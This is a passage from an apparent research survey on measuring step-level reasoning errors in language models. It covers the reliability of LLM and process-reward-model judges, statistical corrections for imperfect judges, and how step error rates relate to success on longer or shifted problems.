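The judges had not become much better at checking reasoning, though. The gain came from traces with wrong answers, where sensitivity rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, average sensitivity fell from about 52% to about 44%, which could be chance. A rule that flags a trace whenever its final answer is wrong, without reading the steps, scores 0.888 on the same data.

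Only the traces with right answers matter for a trace error rate. On those, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers then took flawed traces with wrong answers and told the judges that each trace's answer was correct. Judges flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. In 98 of those cases, the judge passed the trace when given the false answer.

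Conversely, when the researchers paired an error-free trace with a false answer that contradicted it, the judge's flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked an intermediate step as wrong rather than the conclusion, so a wrong answer key can lead a judge to report step errors that do not exist. Wrong keys are not rare on hard problems. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers examined closely, they considered 16 reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

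Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, found that showing the answer had almost no effect. They asked four models to find wrong steps in PRMBench, another step-checking benchmark, with and without the answer, and compared each model's results on three groups of errors. Eleven of the 12 differences were not statistically significant, and the twelfth was tiny. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because gains on some traces and losses on others can cancel out in an average over all traces.

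Withholding the answer does not fully solve the problem, because a strong judge can work it out. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 mathematics solutions with right answers and bad reasoning. They started from sound solutions and damaged them in one of four ways:

- deleting a necessary step
- shuffling the steps
- removing a needed fact from the problem
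- replacing the argument with a circular one

Nine reasoning models then graded the resulting solutions. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. The models marked down a smaller share of solutions that had bad reasoning but the right answer: 25.2% for OpenAI's o1, 51.6% for GPT-5 and 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine. A group of 195 people with at least a secondary education marked down 74.5% of such solutions on a subset of the easier problems.

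One of the damaged solutions is for a problem about Henry, who makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance remaining after the first stop and 25 miles as the distance between the stops, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected the missing step but accepted it, on the grounds that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally".

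To test whether the right answer was causing such verdicts, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Depending on the model, between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped to rejection.

These figures probably overstate how badly the same judges would do on errors that policies make naturally. Every judge did poorly on deleted steps, but people were close to chance on those too, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* would not count an omitted step as an error. Although the prompt told the judges to penalise logical leaps, a judge that fails to penalise one may still catch a false statement.

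### Process reward models and their labels

Process reward models can also label steps. To judge a whole trace, a researcher can flag it if any step scores below a threshold such as 0.5. The reliability of these judgments depends heavily on the labels used to train the model.

Some of those labels come from people, as in the studies by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues. The cheaper alternative is the rollout. To label step 4 of a trace, a program gives a policy the problem and the first four steps, has it finish the solution several times, and counts how many of the endings reach the correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* gives two ways to turn the count into a label. If $c_k$ is 1 when ending $k$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

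$$\text{soft label}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k,\qquad \text{hard label}=\max_k c_k$$

The soft label is the share of endings that are right. The hard label is 1 ("correct") if at least one ending is right.

Both labels measure whether the policy can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the policy notices and repairs a wrong step in 10% of its attempts. With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds, which gives the wrong step the hard label "correct", is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If a step is right but the policy can finish the solution in only one of 20 attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labeled "incorrect".

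The face-mask trace would probably pass too, because after the sentence claiming there are two days in a day, a policy only has to multiply 6 by 2 to reach the correct answer.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* compared hard rollout labels with human labels for the same steps. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the rollouts. The researchers then used a second model to find rollouts that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step, and stopped counting those as successes. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%.

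Better labels also produce better process reward models. A model trained on 128,000 traces with plain rollout labels averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench. After the researchers filtered out the repaired steps, the same model trained on the same traces averaged 44.3. When they also let the model revise labels over several rounds of training, wherever the labels strongly conflicted with its predictions, the average rose to 57.4.

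Rollout labels make it hard to test whether step errors predict success on unfamiliar problems. A step's label depends on whether continuations from it reach the correct final answer, so a policy that often reaches that answer even after a wrong step will appear to make fewer wrong steps. A rollout-based error rate might therefore predict success on unfamiliar problems by reflecting this ability, even if the correctness of the steps does not predict that success.

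Sun and colleagues also tested process reward models on their damaged solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the bad solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers, and only 49% of those with a deleted step. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may score each step without taking enough account of earlier steps, so it accepts a valid step in the wrong place. Training on rollouts may also have led it to accept gaps, because a strong policy can fill in a missing step and still get the right answer.

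### Judging each step from sound premises only

A judge that reads a whole trace at once can mistake a propagated error for a sound step. In the algebra example from the previous section, the final step, x = 5, looks correct given the equation before it, but that equation is wrong.

You and colleagues designed a method called ARES to avoid this. It hides every step that has already failed. First, a language model estimates the probability that the problem statement implies step 1. The program then keeps step 1 with that probability and discards it otherwise. The model judges step 2 from the problem statement plus step 1 if the program kept it, and so on to the end of the trace. The program repeats the whole process $N$ times with fresh random draws, and the score of step $k$ is the average

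$$\hat\tau_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{E}(P_i,\,s_k)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of premises that survived in run $i$, $s_k$ is the step, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the premises imply the step.

For example, suppose step 1 follows from the problem with probability 0.9. Step 2 follows with probability 0.8 if step 1 is available, and with probability 0.1 if it is not. The score of step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. In the algebra example, the problem gives 2/5, so nearly every run discards the step that miscopies it as 3/5. The next equation does not follow from the original one, so those runs discard it too. The model then has to judge x = 5 from the original equation alone, which does not support it.

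The method comes with a statistical guarantee. With enough runs, every score in a trace of $m$ steps is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$. Enough means

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence require 300 runs. But the guarantee covers only the error from averaging a limited number of runs. If the language model wrongly labels one claim as implying another, averaging 300 runs will not correct the mistake.

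ARES does best on long artificial chains of reasoning with many propagated errors, where You et al. report an F1 score of 90.3%, 27.6 points above the best alternative. Its advantage is smaller or absent on more ordinary material. On PRMBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judging model, ARES scored 0.640 and a plain judge that read the whole trace scored 0.643. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 0.636 and the plain judge 0.675.

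ARES marks propagated errors as wrong, so it suits a step error fraction that counts them. It is less useful for a first-error rate, because there are no bad steps before the first error for it to exclude.

### Probes and programs

Unlike the labellers described so far, which read only the text, a probe uses the model's internal state while the model writes. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) attached small networks called uncertainty heads to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, without changing the models. For each token, the head receives data on how much attention the model paid to the previous one to three tokens and how strongly it favoured each of the leading candidates for the next token. The head uses this data to estimate how likely the whole step is to be wrong.

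The heads have fewer than 10 million parameters, while many process reward models have 7 or 8 billion. Ni and colleagues trained the heads only on mathematics, using about 32,000 traces, then tested them on mathematics and two unfamiliar kinds of task: planning (such as arranging trips and meetings) and general-knowledge questions. They report that the heads match or beat process reward models up to 810 times their size, with the clearest advantage on the unfamiliar tasks. They suggest that process reward models often overfit to the reasoning patterns of one domain, whereas signs of uncertainty inside the model carry over better to other domains.

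If that is right, probes would be valuable for studying distribution shift, because their accuracy would fall less when the problems change. However, DeepSeek-R1 produced both the labels used to train the heads and the labels Ni and colleagues tested them against, with access to the correct answer in both cases. A head that had learned DeepSeek-R1's labeling biases, including any tendency to accept bad steps that lead to right answers, would be marked correct for repeating them.

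Ni and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1's labels against human labels. The two matched on 95% of 17,067 steps from competition-style mathematics, 91% to 96% of steps in the planning tasks and 87% of steps in formal-style proofs. The samples outside mathematics contained only 100 to 300 steps each. These figures cover all steps, most of which are presumably right, so they give little information about how many wrong steps DeepSeek-R1 missed in solutions with right answers.

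A probe is also specific to one model, so comparing two policies would require two probes. A difference in the measured error rates could then come from the probes rather than the policies.

Programs label steps most reliably, but they need tasks with exact rules, such as the artificial word problems and mazes that some researchers use to train small models. Ordinary word problems lack such rules. Uesato and colleagues labelled steps by matching their intermediate numerical results, then trained a reward model on the labels. When they used that model to choose among solutions, 15.9% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for a reward model trained on human labels.

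### Correcting the rate for an imperfect judge

If a researcher knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can remove the judge's average error from a measured rate. The judge flags real errors at the rate of its sensitivity, and flags error-free traces at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true rate})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

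Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the true trace error rate is 3%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The judge correctly flags 2.7% of all traces and wrongly flags 4.85%, so the measured error rate is 7.55%, about two and a half times the true rate. Applying the formula gives (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03, which is the true rate.

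Real judges can be much worse than this one. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a sensitivity of 67.8% and a specificity of 79.3%. With those values, the measured error rate for the same policy would be 22%.

The correction fails when a judge barely distinguishes good traces from bad. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97.2% of flawed traces, the highest sensitivity of the eight judges, but it also flagged 92.2% of error-free ones. The formula's denominator is then 0.972 + 0.078 − 1 = 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

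To correct a trace error rate, researchers also have to measure the judge's sensitivity on flawed traces with right answers. If they measure it mainly on traces with wrong answers, they will overestimate it, especially if the judge can see the answer, and the corrected rate will be too low.

### When the problems change

Now suppose the researcher moves the same policy and the same judge to unfamiliar problems. The policy still makes an error in 3% of its right-answer traces, and the judge still catches 90% of them, but its specificity falls from 95% to 88%. The judge now reports

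$$0.03\times0.90+0.97\times0.12=14.3\%$$

The reported rate has nearly doubled, from 7.6% to 14.3%, because the judge got worse, although the policy has not changed. Correcting with the judge's old specificity doesn't help much, because it gives an estimated true rate of 11%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the policy's reasoning had become much worse under the shift.

Longer traces alone can produce a fall of that size, even if the judge is as accurate as before on every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. It then passes 95% of error-free traces with ten steps (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951), but only 88% of those with 25 steps.

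Harder problems appear to lower specificity too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* reports how often each judge passed error-free solutions on ProcessBench, and how often it found the first error in flawed ones. The table compares GSM8K, the easiest of the four datasets, with Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems.

| Judge | Error-free solutions passed, GSM8K | Error-free solutions passed, Omni-MATH | First errors found, GSM8K | First errors found, Omni-MATH |
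|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.9% | 90.9% | 62.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.4% | 83.0% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

GPT-4o's false alarms rose from 9% of error-free solutions to 34%, and all three judges found fewer of the real errors. False alarms raise the observed error rate and missed errors lower it. The sizes of both changes differ from judge to judge, so nobody can predict the net effect from results on easy problems. A judge therefore has to be validated again on the new problems before anyone can rely on the error rates it reports there.

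That validation needs a large sample. Suppose people check 200 error-free traces from the unfamiliar problems and find that the judge passes 88% of them. The 95% confidence interval on that figure is about ±4.5 points, which becomes about ±5.6 points in the corrected error rate. That margin is too wide to be useful for a policy whose true error rate is 3%. People would have to check more than 6,000 error-free traces to reduce it to ±1 point.

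When errors are rare, it is more efficient to use the judge as a filter and have people read what it flags. Out of 1,000 traces from the unfamiliar problems, the judge in the example would flag about 143, of which 27 would contain a real error. The other three flawed traces would be among the 857 it passed, so people would also need to read a random sample of those to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

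## How step errors turn into wrong answers

The simplest model of how step errors turn into wrong answers makes three assumptions. Every step goes wrong with the same probability $e$, errors are independent of one another, and the policy never repairs an error, so a single one ruins the answer. The chance of a right answer after $n$ steps is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

The success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps if the error rate per step is 1%, and after 138 steps if it is 0.5%.

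*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of an error-free trace as a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct. This factorization holds for any policy. The simple model also assumes that every factor equals $1-e$, which makes $e$ the first-error rate.

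Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a policy can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For $s$ = 50% and a small $e$, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by $e$, so small gains in accuracy matter most when accuracy is already high. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 90.5% extends the task by less than half a step, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% extends it by 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can hide fast progress on long tasks. They note that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula can support optimism or pessimism about long tasks, depending on how low one expects $e$ to get.

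The formula is also the main reason to expect a step error rate to predict results on longer problems. Policies with step error rates of 1% and 0.5% solve 90% and 95% of ten-step problems, a difference that is easy to overlook, but they solve 37% and 61% of 100-step problems. Small errors in measuring the rate grow in the same way. If a researcher knows only that the rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the predicted success rate on 100-step problems could be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

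If the simple model were true, accuracy would determine the step error rate, and nobody would need to look at the steps. A policy that solves 90.4% of ten-step problems would have a step error rate of 1%, because 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. Two policies with equal accuracy on problems of equal length would have equal step error rates, and no right answer would ever come with a wrong step. Step errors can therefore predict success better than answers do only where at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

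### Hard problems and hard steps

Suppose a policy makes no errors on half of its problems and gets 4% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate across problems is 2%. If each problem has 50 steps, it solves all of the easy half and 13% of the hard half, or 56% overall. A policy with a uniform error rate of 2% solves 36%. At 200 steps, the uneven policy still solves half of its problems, while the uniform one solves fewer than 2%.

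This can make an extrapolation too low or too high. On ten-step problems, the uneven policy's first-error rate is 1.8%, because steps in hard problems are no longer counted after the first error. At that rate, the simple model predicts 40% success at 50 steps, which is too low if the mix of problems stays the same. If the new problems are all hard, the success rate is 13% and the prediction is far too high.

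Steps within a single problem differ in difficulty too. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) computed the soft rollout label (the share of continuations that reach the right answer) at many points in each trace, using 128 continuations each time. A sharp jump in this share means the trace has just got past a step on which the model usually fails. Among traces that reached right answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, between 36% and 62% had such a jump, depending on which of six models wrote them. They conclude that most of the difficulty is concentrated in a few key steps. For example, one older AIME problem becomes easy for anyone who notices that the product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus one, is always a square (28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 = 869²).

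Accuracy then depends on the number of hard steps rather than the length of the trace. If a 50-step trace has one step that fails 30% of the time and the others never fail, the model solves 70% of the problems, and adding another 50 easy steps doesn't change that rate. With five such hard steps, it solves 17%. Researchers can't reliably identify the hard steps by reading the trace. In one trace by Qwen2.5-1.5B, getting through the part that looked hardest barely raised the model's chance of success, while completing a simple-looking calculation near the end raised it a lot.

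### Repair

Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, which the simple model rules out. Suppose a policy makes an error on 2% of the steps that it begins in a correct state, and once it has made an error, repairs it with a probability of 20% at each later step. In the long run, as many traces enter the error state at each step as leave it. If $r$ is the repair rate, the share of traces in error settles at

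$$\frac{e}{e+r}=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.20}=9\%$$

The table compares this policy with the two from the previous example.

| Policy | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors on every problem, no repair | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| No errors on half the problems, 4% on the rest, no repair | 83% | 56% | 51% |
| 2% errors, 20% repair | 92% | 91% | 91% |

On ten-step problems, the three policies are within about ten points of one another in accuracy. On 100-step problems, their accuracy ranges from 13% to 91%, even though a researcher could describe all three as having a 2% error rate.

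With repair, long-run accuracy depends on the ratio of $e$ to $r$. A policy that makes twice as many errors but repairs them twice as fast does equally well in the long run. One that makes half as many errors (1%) but repairs only 2% of them per step ends up in error 33% of the time. The repairing policy in the table also has a high trace error rate if repaired mistakes count. At 50 steps, 60% of its right answers come from traces that contain a wrong step.

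The study by Bachmann and colleagues suggests that recovery is common. In 5% to 41% of the traces that ended in a right answer, the chance of success had dropped sharply at some point, usually because the model had taken an unpromising approach. But a model can also reach a right answer after bad steps by guessing. In up to 20% of the traces, depending on the model, the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end and then jumped. When the researchers read such traces, they found that the model had nearly always guessed. Guesses were most common in the smallest of the non-reasoning models, and Qwen3-32B, the largest reasoning model in the comparison, had none.

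An unfamiliar kind of problem might lower the repair rate without changing the error rate. If $e$ stays at 2% and $r$ falls from 20% to 5%, the share of traces in error rises from 9% to 29%, while the first-error rate stays the same.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether one error makes the next more likely, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The researchers score a turn as right if the total changed by the right amount, even if the old total was wrong, so they don't count an earlier error again.

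In a test of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result, but accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on.

The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when tested on lookup or addition alone, but they made errors when they had to do both while keeping track of a total. An error rate measured on isolated operations can therefore be much lower than the rate for the same operations in a long trace.

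Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a long conversation. They replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm, though models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

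Self-conditioning only affects a run after its first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a run with no errors. After that mistake, it makes recovery less likely and adds more wrong steps to failed traces. These extra errors inflate the step error fraction, as they did for policy A in the earlier comparison with policy B.

The Qwen3 models, however, have a thinking mode, trained through reinforcement learning, in which they write out reasoning before each reply. In that mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Prompting the Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text soon used up the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

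Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may do better because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped an ordinary model, so deletion probably explains at least part of the difference.

The experiment tested the effect of errors in earlier replies, but not of errors earlier in the same stretch of reasoning, which are the ones a step error rate counts. A thinking model that is unaffected by a wrong total from turn 50 might still make a mistake because of a wrong line it has just written.

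Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, managed no more than six words. Of the 2025 thinking models, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps.

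The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks covering household tasks in a text world, online shopping and general research questions. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledged that whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks.

### Errors of a few kinds

Longer problems can change the kinds of errors a model makes as well as their number. Li and colleagues gave four open models seven tasks that could be lengthened without requiring any new skill, such as multiplying longer numbers or tracking a two-valued state through a list of 10 to 50 actions. For each task, they sorted the models' errors into roughly five to ten types, taking the first error in a trace as the best clue to why it failed.

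Most errors in each task were of one or two types. With 50 actions to track, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. The dominant types became much more common as problems got longer, while the share of traces with any other type of error changed only slightly.

This weakens the case for a single average rate. Suppose two policies both have an error rate of 1% on ten-step problems. For policy E, all of it comes from arithmetic slips, which are no more frequent in long problems. For policy F, 0.8% comes from arithmetic slips and 0.2% from recalling the wrong name, and the recall errors rise to 3% in 50-step problems. E then solves 61% of the 50-step problems and F solves 14%. The total rate on short problems gives no hint of this, but a breakdown by type might. (Extrapolation from short problems failed for the small models that Puduppully and colleagues took from 15 operations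 to 23.)

Li and colleagues also traced the errors to specific attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Switching off a single head at the right moment often restored the correct step. Giving the program the exact locations of the errors raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%. The model could evidently do many of the steps it got wrong. However, these were small models, and most were not reasoning models, so current systems may fail differently.

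Errors also recur when a model tries the same problem again. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer competition-style mathematics problems repeatedly, and 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier one to the same problem. Random slips would usually produce more varied answers. When a model could see its previous wrong answer but had no feedback on it, it repeated that answer 62.8% of the time, on average over three benchmarks of mathematics and programming. With feedback, that fell to 35.9%. A policy's repair rate may therefore depend heavily on whether anything in the problem reveals its mistake.

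### States that the teacher never reached

A researcher can measure how often a policy gets the next step wrong by giving it the first few lines of a correct worked solution and checking the line it writes next, or by having it write the whole trace itself. These methods can give very different error rates, and robotics researchers worked out why before language models could reason.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn by copying a teacher, such as a person playing a racing game. The policy trains only on situations the teacher encountered. A mistake may take it to the edge of the track, where the teacher never went, and because it has no examples of what to do there, it can go on to make many more mistakes.

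Suppose the policy makes an error with probability $e$ in the teacher's situations, and a run lasts $T$ steps. An error at the first step can spoil all $T$ steps, an error at the second can spoil $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about

$$e\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr)\approx\frac{eT^2}{2}$$

which is why researchers say that the cost is of order $eT^2$. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, a policy that always got straight back on track would make 0.5 mistakes per run on average. A policy that never recovered would make about 11. At 100 steps the numbers are 1 and 37.

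The number of wrong steps can grow with the square of $T$, but the chance of a wrong answer grows more slowly, because until its first error the policy is still in situations that the teacher also reached. If following the teacher always leads to the right answer, the chance of a wrong one is at most $eT$, or 50% in the 50-step example. This bound is less useful in mathematics. Ross and Bagnell count any departure from the teacher as an error, but a policy can depart from a worked solution by choosing another valid method. If a grader accepts that step, the policy continues from a text unlike any that the researcher tested, and its error rate there could be anything.

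Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the shortfall from learning by copying need not grow in proportion to $T^2$. They analysed policies trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for language models, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. They assumed that some setting of the policy's parameters would reproduce the teacher exactly, and that the same parameters govern every step, as in a language model. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, then for a given number of demonstrations the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ when every step earns a reward. When the total reward has a fixed range, as with a single reward for the final answer, the shortfall does not grow with $T$.

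This result concerns how many demonstrations a policy needs. It doesn't make extrapolating from an error rate measured on worked solutions any safer, and Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still the best possible even in problems with only three states. They also find that the squared term can return when the teacher's actions vary, as they do when people write solutions. Their theorem assumes that the policy is tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on.

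The remedy is to measure errors in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that if $e$ is the error rate in those situations, the extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,e$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is simply the number of mistakes, $u$ is at most 1, so an error rate of 1% over 50 steps costs at most half a mistake on average. The paper's training method, DAgger, follows the same principle. The policy acts, the teacher labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far.

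A reasoning policy's step errors should be measured on traces that the policy wrote itself. Uesato and colleagues did this by having raters check the policies' own solutions. A benchmark in which a policy continues someone else's correct solution does not meet this standard. Step errors on unfamiliar problems should likewise be measured on the policy's traces for those problems, because its traces for familiar problems contain different situations.

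### Errors that the answer does not use

The calculations so far treat a trace as one chain in which every step builds on the last. But long traces from reasoning models contain side branches, such as abandoned approaches and repeated checks, and a wrong step in one of these may not affect the answer.

*ReasoningFlow* maps these branches in 1,260 traces from five models, three of which are reasoning models. Google's Gemini models split each trace into statements of at most one sentence and linked each statement to the earlier ones it relies on. For the mathematics and science problems, a Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was valid, given the steps closely linked to it.

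Only 14.4% of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' traces led to a wrong final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and the remaining 79.6% had no connection to a final answer.

Some of this is the result of repair. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace. When a check led to an explicit correction, the judge rated 64% of the original steps as valid, compared with 84% of their replacements. Surprisingly, most of the corrected steps were therefore already valid, but the share of invalid steps still fell from 36% to 16%. Steps that the models later commented on favourably were valid 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they commented on negatively.

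The 79.6% is a rough figure. When the researchers checked 153 of the errors the judge had flagged, 19.6% were not errors and another 19.0% were only "somewhat" errors. They did not check how many errors the judge had missed. The links are even less certain. On traces that people had annotated from scratch, the best automatic annotator scored 0.646 for finding and labelling links, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotator misses a link, an error that the answer depends on can appear unused. The links also describe how steps relate in the text, and *ReasoningFlow* found that they match poorly with how much one step influences another inside the network. An error with no visible connection to the answer could still make later steps worse, as in self-conditioning.

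Even so, the number of errors in a long trace is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 456 statements per trace on the AIME problems. Suppose a policy writes 400-step traces and gets 5% of the steps wrong, or 20 per trace. Under the simple model, its chance of a right answer would be about one in a billion. But if nearly all of those errors are on branches it abandons, it could still solve most of its problems. A policy that tries four approaches to a problem will usually make more errors than one that tries only one, but it may well be more likely to find the answer.

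To predict whether the final answer is correct, it makes more sense to trace back from it through the steps it depends on and look for errors there. Errors in abandoned steps are still worth recording separately, because they show how often the model has to correct itself. If the model gets worse at noticing its mistakes on unfamiliar problems, errors that it used to abandon will start to affect the answer.

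## How to measure robustness to shift and test a prediction of it

A policy is robust to a shift if it stays accurate when the problems change in that way. It can be robust to one shift and not to another, so anyone claiming that step errors predict robustness has to specify the shift and the score used to measure robustness.

### Kinds of shift

The face-mask problem, in which Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time, can illustrate the shifts that researchers use:

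- more steps, if the problem also gives the price of a mask and asks for the total cost
- changed numbers or names, if Maria goes out five times a day
- a small edit that changes the required method, if each outing takes one more change of mask than the one before, so that multiplying three by two no longer works
- a new topic, such as the angles of a triangle
- a new problem generator, if a different team or program writes problems of the same general kind
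- a new format, if the facts appear in a table or contain typing errors

Early benchmarks mostly changed the numbers and names in existing problems. GSM-Symbolic did this with GSM8K, and Functional-MATH with MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that many benchmarks alter existing problems without making them much harder.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, compared this kind of change with small edits that require a different method. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had mathematically trained PhD students write two variants of each, one with a simple edit and one with a hard edit. Both edits change about equally little of the text, but the original method still works only after the simple one.

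The simple edits had little effect on most of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 62.0%, and o1-mini rose from 94.3% to 95.0%. The 2024 study behind Functional-MATH had reported relative losses of 58% to 80%, so Huang and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign of progress. Every model did worse on the hard edits, where o1-mini scored 78.5% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. All 18 models date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may well score higher.

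One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter therefore needs the middle seat, and the probability drops to 1/36. In one trace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that all three must sit together, but then reused the old solution and answered 1/12. A grader who checked only whether each statement was true might find nothing wrong before the answer.

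*OMEGA* (2025) divides unfamiliar mathematics problems into three groups. Some are more complex versions of familiar problems. Others require the model to combine strategies it learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials. The rest require a different approach because the familiar strategy doesn't help.

The best-studied changes of generator come from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers rebuilt well-known test sets by closely following the original procedure. The small remaining differences still changed the models' accuracy substantially.

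### Task, length and format in one experiment

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested several shifts on the same models. They trained language models from scratch on puzzles that each give a string of letters and two operations to apply to it. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. An operation can be a substitution, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet (APPL becomes NCCY), or a move, which takes the first letter to the end (APPL becomes PPLA). The researchers generated all the training data, so they knew exactly which test problems were unfamiliar.

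The models were perfect on pairs of operations they had trained on. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs, only 0.01% of their traces on the fourth were fully right. If the fourth pair was two substitutions, the intermediate string was always right but the answer was almost always wrong. In training, a first substitution had always been followed by a move, and the models seem to have continued as if a move came next.

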